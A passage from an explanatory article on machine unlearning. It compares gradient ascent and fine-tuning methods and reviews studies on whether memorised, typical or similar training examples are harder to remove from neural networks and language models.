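Here η is the step size, g_keep is the average gradient over a batch of remaining examples, and g_remove is the average over a batch of examples to be removed. The rule is fine-tuning alone when α is 0 and gradient ascent alone when α is 1. Developers add fine-tuning because gradient ascent alone tends to make the whole model much worse, according to Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*.

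Gradient ascent does not use the retrained model, so the developer has to decide when to stop. In the earlier example, a single weight fits the only photograph of a bird species. The weight is 0.909 after training and would be 0 after retraining without the photograph. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent brings it to about 0.03 after 13 steps. After 20 steps it is about −2.5, much further from the retrained value than it was at the start.

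### Why the loss rises on similar examples too

A small gradient ascent step on an example z changes the loss on another example q by approximately

η ∇ℓ(w, q)ᵀ ∇ℓ(w, z)

where w stands for the weights. Suppose a model has two weights, and its gradients are (3, 4) for one photograph of a cat, (4, 3) for another cat and (4, −3) for a truck. With a step size of 0.01, gradient ascent on the first cat raises the loss on it by 0.25. It also raises the loss on the second cat by 0.24, because the two gradients are nearly parallel. The loss on the truck stays the same, because its gradient is at right angles to the first cat's.

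Fine-tuning on the second cat while removing the first protects the second but almost cancels the removal. With α at 0.5, a combined step raises the loss on the first cat by 0.005, compared with 0.125 for the same step without fine-tuning.

Slow progress is a failure only if the retrained model is far from the current one. Suppose a thousand photographs of cats all have the loss (w − 1)², where w is now a single weight. Training sets w to 1, and so does retraining without one of the photographs. If w starts at 1.01, with a step size of 0.1 and α at 0.3, the combined rule shrinks the distance from 1 by 8% per step and brings w back to the retrained value. With α at 0.7, the distance grows by 8% per step. This raises the loss on the removed photograph, but because all the photographs have the same loss, it rises equally on the other 999.

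### Evidence that well-learned examples resist removal

Chang and Khanna count removal as successful if the weights leave the trained solution. In their theory, this depends on alignment, a measure of how much the losses on different examples curve in the same directions. If the losses on n examples each curve equally strongly in a single direction, alignment is n when the directions are all the same and 1 when they are at right angles to each other. For removal, they measure alignment between pairs made up of one remaining example and one to be removed. They prove that the weights leave the trained solution once the curvature exceeds a threshold proportional to this alignment.

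Alignment is the proposed explanation for the result about signal and noise. In each artificial image, one half carries a signal that reveals the class and the other half is random noise. Random noise patterns are nearly at right angles to one another, so alignment should be low when the network has to memorise them. Images with a strong signal push the network in similar directions, so alignment should be high.

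The theorem supports this only loosely. It gives an upper limit on alignment, and ignoring constant factors, that limit is at most twice as high for very strong signals as for very weak ones. The upper limit on curvature also rises with the signal, and higher curvature makes escape easier, so the proof doesn't show which effect is larger.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Chang and Khanna added different amounts of noise to the images, trained a network on each version and then edited each network to remove a tenth of its training images. After 450 steps of the combined rule, the average loss on the removed images was about 2.5 with the least noise and 5.6 with the most. This agrees with their prediction, although the results varied widely. But a network that guesses evenly among the ten classes has a loss of 2.3, and a retrained network would probably have a much lower loss than that on the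 removed images. All the edited networks therefore probably had a much higher loss on those images than retraining would have produced.

In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) measured how much unlearning damaged other predictions in a translation model with 220 million weights. They added sets of 512 ordinary sentence pairs and sets of 512 random ten-character strings to its training data, some once and others ten or a hundred times. They then ran gradient ascent on one set at a time, without fine-tuning on the remaining data.

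Removing the random strings hardly affected translation quality, but removing ordinary sentences quickly reduced it. A reference model that had never trained on any of these sets did not show this loss, so the damage came from the removal method, gradient ascent. This method also affected similar sentences elsewhere in the training data.

Baluta and colleagues' measure compares the loss on a sentence with the losses on other unseen sentences, so it stays about the same if the loss on all unseen text rises together. This could explain why similar sentences from outside the training data hardly changed on the measure, even if translation in general got worse.

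*On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, by Pan, Ying and colleagues, concludes that the examples easiest to learn are often the hardest to remove, which also seems to support the original claim. They measured how readily networks learned each example and how many steps it took to push its estimated effect below a threshold. But the rank correlations between the two were weak and inconsistent, at about 0.2 or less in either direction. In a CIFAR-10 network, examples with high curvature tended to be both harder to learn and harder to remove, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

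Pan and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that makes the estimated effects of different examples more equal. In the CIFAR-10 network, this and a second penalty cut removal time from 3.84 seconds to 1.04, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Removal was faster when the network relied less on particular examples.

### Similar examples that remain

When a typical example is removed, many similar ones usually remain in the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Forgetting Similar Samples*. They added altered copies of chosen images, or paraphrases of chosen questions and answers, to the training data, then removed only the originals.

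Xu and colleagues retrained the image networks from scratch and tried to reconstruct each removed image from the new network. The reconstruction still closely resembled the removed image only if altered copies of it remained in the training data. They also tested eight removal methods that edit the model, using language models with about one to three billion weights. The models' answers to the removed questions generally stayed closer to the original answers when paraphrases remained in the training data.

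Xu and colleagues conclude that even full retraining fails to remove all of an example's influence. But the remaining influence comes from altered copies of the example, which were not part of the removal request. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the original is hard to remove.

### Evidence that memorised examples are harder to remove

*Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) judges removal by how closely the edited model matches one retrained without the example. It calculates each example's privacy loss, which limits how much the distributions of models trained with and without that example can differ. Unlike the limit in differential privacy, which is the same for every possible example, this one depends on the size of the example's own gradients during training. An example whose gradients stay small can have moved the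 weights only slightly, and its privacy loss is low.

The theory covers training and fine-tuning with added random noise. It measures the difference between distributions by Rényi divergence, which is zero if they are identical and large if some models are much more likely under one than the other. Each fine-tuning step reduces the limit on the divergence by a constant factor. Leaving out some terms for how far the original training was from settling down, a sufficient number of steps is

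A · ln( B · privacy loss / allowed divergence )

for some constants A and B. If A is 100, for instance, an example with ten times the privacy loss needs about 230 more steps.

This result applies to single examples, but the experiments removed sets of 1,000. Sepahvand and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number pictures. They ranked the images by privacy loss and formed five sets, ranging from low to high loss. To remove a set, they fine-tuned the networks on the remaining images until measures such as accuracy on the removed images came within 5% of a retrained network's.

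Sets with a higher average privacy loss took more steps, with or without added noise. They also started with a higher loss barrier between the original and retrained networks. Fine-tuning lowered the barrier to about the level between two separately retrained networks. When training adds no noise, the privacy loss only ranks examples, because its calculation assumes a small amount of noise.

The lone bird photograph helps explain the extra steps. None of the remaining photographs affects the weight that fits the bird photograph, so fine-tuning can change that weight only through the penalty on large weights or through added noise.

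Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped images by Feldman's memorisation score. They removed sets of 3,000 images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and rated each result by

(1 − d_remove) · (1 − d_keep) · (1 − d_test)

where each d is the difference in accuracy between the edited and retrained networks, measured on the removed, remaining and test images respectively. The rating is 1 if all three accuracies match. If they differ by 0.1, 0.02 and 0.03, it is about 0.86.

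Most methods did best on the least memorised images and worst on the most memorised ones. For the least memorised set, the original network already had a good rating before any removal. Two methods that train the network to give the removed images wrong labels showed the opposite pattern. This training makes sense for memorised images, which a network retrained without them would often get wrong, but much less for typical images, which it would still label correctly.

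Zhao and colleagues also found that every method did worse when the removed and remaining images were more entangled, meaning they overlapped more in the network's internal representation. The two relabelling methods did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a network that learns a wrong label for one image will also give that label to close neighbours. This is the best evidence here that resemblance to other examples can obstruct removal even when the aim is to match retraining. It shows that entanglement makes these editing methods less accurate, but it doesn't show that the original network was far from the retrained one.

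### Two measures of success

Most of the apparent conflict disappears in the earlier example of the cat and the mislabelled dog. Networks label the cat correctly almost as often without training on it, so a network trained on the cat needs almost no change to match one retrained without it. Making the network mislabel the cat would take a large change, which would also affect its predictions for other cats.

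A network that hadn't trained on the dog picture would rarely predict its wrong label, so the original network must change a lot to match a retrained one. But few other predictions depend on what the network memorised about this picture, so gradient ascent can make the change while disturbing them less. Chang and Khanna would count the dog as easier to remove, while Sepahvand and colleagues would count it as harder. Both could be right, because they measure difficulty differently.

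Baluta and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. After one pass of gradient ascent over all the ordinary sentences, the model's losses on them were very different from the reference model's. When they stopped earlier, the losses were closer, so some of the damage came from pushing the model past the point that retraining would have reached.

A developer may want a model to stop producing a particular text, even if a retrained model would produce it. In that case, the damage to similar predictions is a real drawback, and good generalisation can increase that damage. But suppressing the text goes beyond removing the effect of one example.

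### One example or a thousand

Most of these experiments removed many examples at once, and the results may not hold for removing just one. In a smaller experiment, Chang and Khanna removed 25 of 50 training images. Removing half the data can change what a retrained network learns about every class, which removing one typical image usually can't do.

When several examples are removed together, the effect of each step also depends on how closely their gradients align. Baluta and colleagues used batches of 32. If all 32 gradients in a batch were parallel and equally long, a step along their average would raise the loss on each example as much as a step on that example alone. If they were equally long but at right angles to one another, the loss on each would rise by only 1/32 as much. This may be why the random strings took more steps to remove than the ordinary sentences, even though removing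 them did less damage. Averaging has no such effect when there is only one example to remove.

Chang and Khanna's theorem relies partly on the random choice of examples in each batch to drive the weights away from the trained solution. When only one example is being removed, the only random choice is which of the remaining examples go into each batch.

In *Instance-Level Difficulty* (2025), Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues removed one image at a time from networks trained on three image datasets. They counted a removal as successful if it lowered the predicted probability of the image's label without harming predictions on test images. With three of the four removal methods they tested, harm to test predictions explained nearly all the variation in success, so removing some images did much more damage than removing others.

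Rizwan and colleagues found that the density of similar images in the training data did not predict which images would most disturb other predictions when removed. This is evidence against a simple rule that typical examples cause the most damage. The result depends on how the researchers measured similarity, since two images can look alike and still have different gradients.

Rizwan and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main comparison because earlier studies had found it ineffective for removing single examples, particularly when many similar ones remain in the training data. They count removal as a failure if the network still predicts the removed image correctly. But if the image is typical, a correct prediction may be the right result, because a network retrained without the image might also predict it correctly.

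### How the order of training affects removal

Local unlearning methods, such as gradient ascent, use only gradients from the examples to be removed. Gradient ascent applies the same rule to a model whatever its training history. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove that it therefore cannot match retraining for every order of training.

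Their proof concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and the other trains on B and then on A. Each stage minimises

‖Xw − y‖² + μ‖w − w_previous‖²

where X holds the inputs, y the correct outputs and w the weights. The second term penalises moving away from the weights of the previous stage, with a strength of μ. The two orders generally lead to different weights. If both models then go through t steps of gradient ascent on the same k examples, with inputs X_U, the difference between their weights becomes

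Δₜ = ( I + (2η/k) X_Uᵀ X_U )ᵗ Δ₀

where Δ₀ is the difference at the start. Suppose there is one example to remove, it involves a single weight with an input of 1, and the step size is 0.1. The difference in that weight then grows by 20% per step, so a difference of 0.01 becomes about 0.95 after 25 steps. After enough steps, the two models cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

Yu and colleagues assume that both models should match one retrained model. If retraining repeats the original order of the stages, each model has its own target, the retrained model it should match. Their conclusion still holds for long runs of gradient ascent, because the edited models move apart without limit while the distance between their targets stays fixed. But the theorem doesn't rule out both models coming close to their targets if the developer stops after a few steps. It also makes no assumption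 about how well the models generalise, so it doesn't show that good generalisation causes the problem.

To test this in language models, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 billion to 14 billion weights, on four datasets in turn. The dataset to be removed had about 4,500 examples and came first, second, third or last. They then applied three local methods, including gradient ascent, to remove it.

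The results depended heavily on the order of the datasets in training. One pass of gradient ascent on the 8-billion-weight Llama model lowered the log probability of the responses to be removed by 14.9 nats when their dataset came first, but by only 2.9 nats when it came last. Removal was slowest for the most recent dataset in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. For two of the larger models, the change in accuracy on maths problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

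The order of training also affected whether removing one text made similar text less likely. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a model on two differently worded versions of each answer, then used gradient ascent to remove one of them. The other version also became much less likely in two of the six training orders, but not in the other four. Similarity between two texts therefore isn't enough to predict whether removing one will disturb the other.

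These experiments removed whole datasets and did not measure how far each model was from its target, a model retrained without that data. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, removed whole classes of images and found that the results of some methods varied greatly with the random seed used to train the original network.

Yu and colleagues' result does not cover methods that also train on the remaining data. These methods can correct differences left over from earlier training. In the example of the thousand cats, the combined rule with an α of 0.3 brings the weight back to 1 from any starting point, because the other 999 photographs determine its value. The weight that fits the lone bird photograph is not corrected this way. Similar examples can therefore make it easier to reach the retrained model when a method uses the remaining data.
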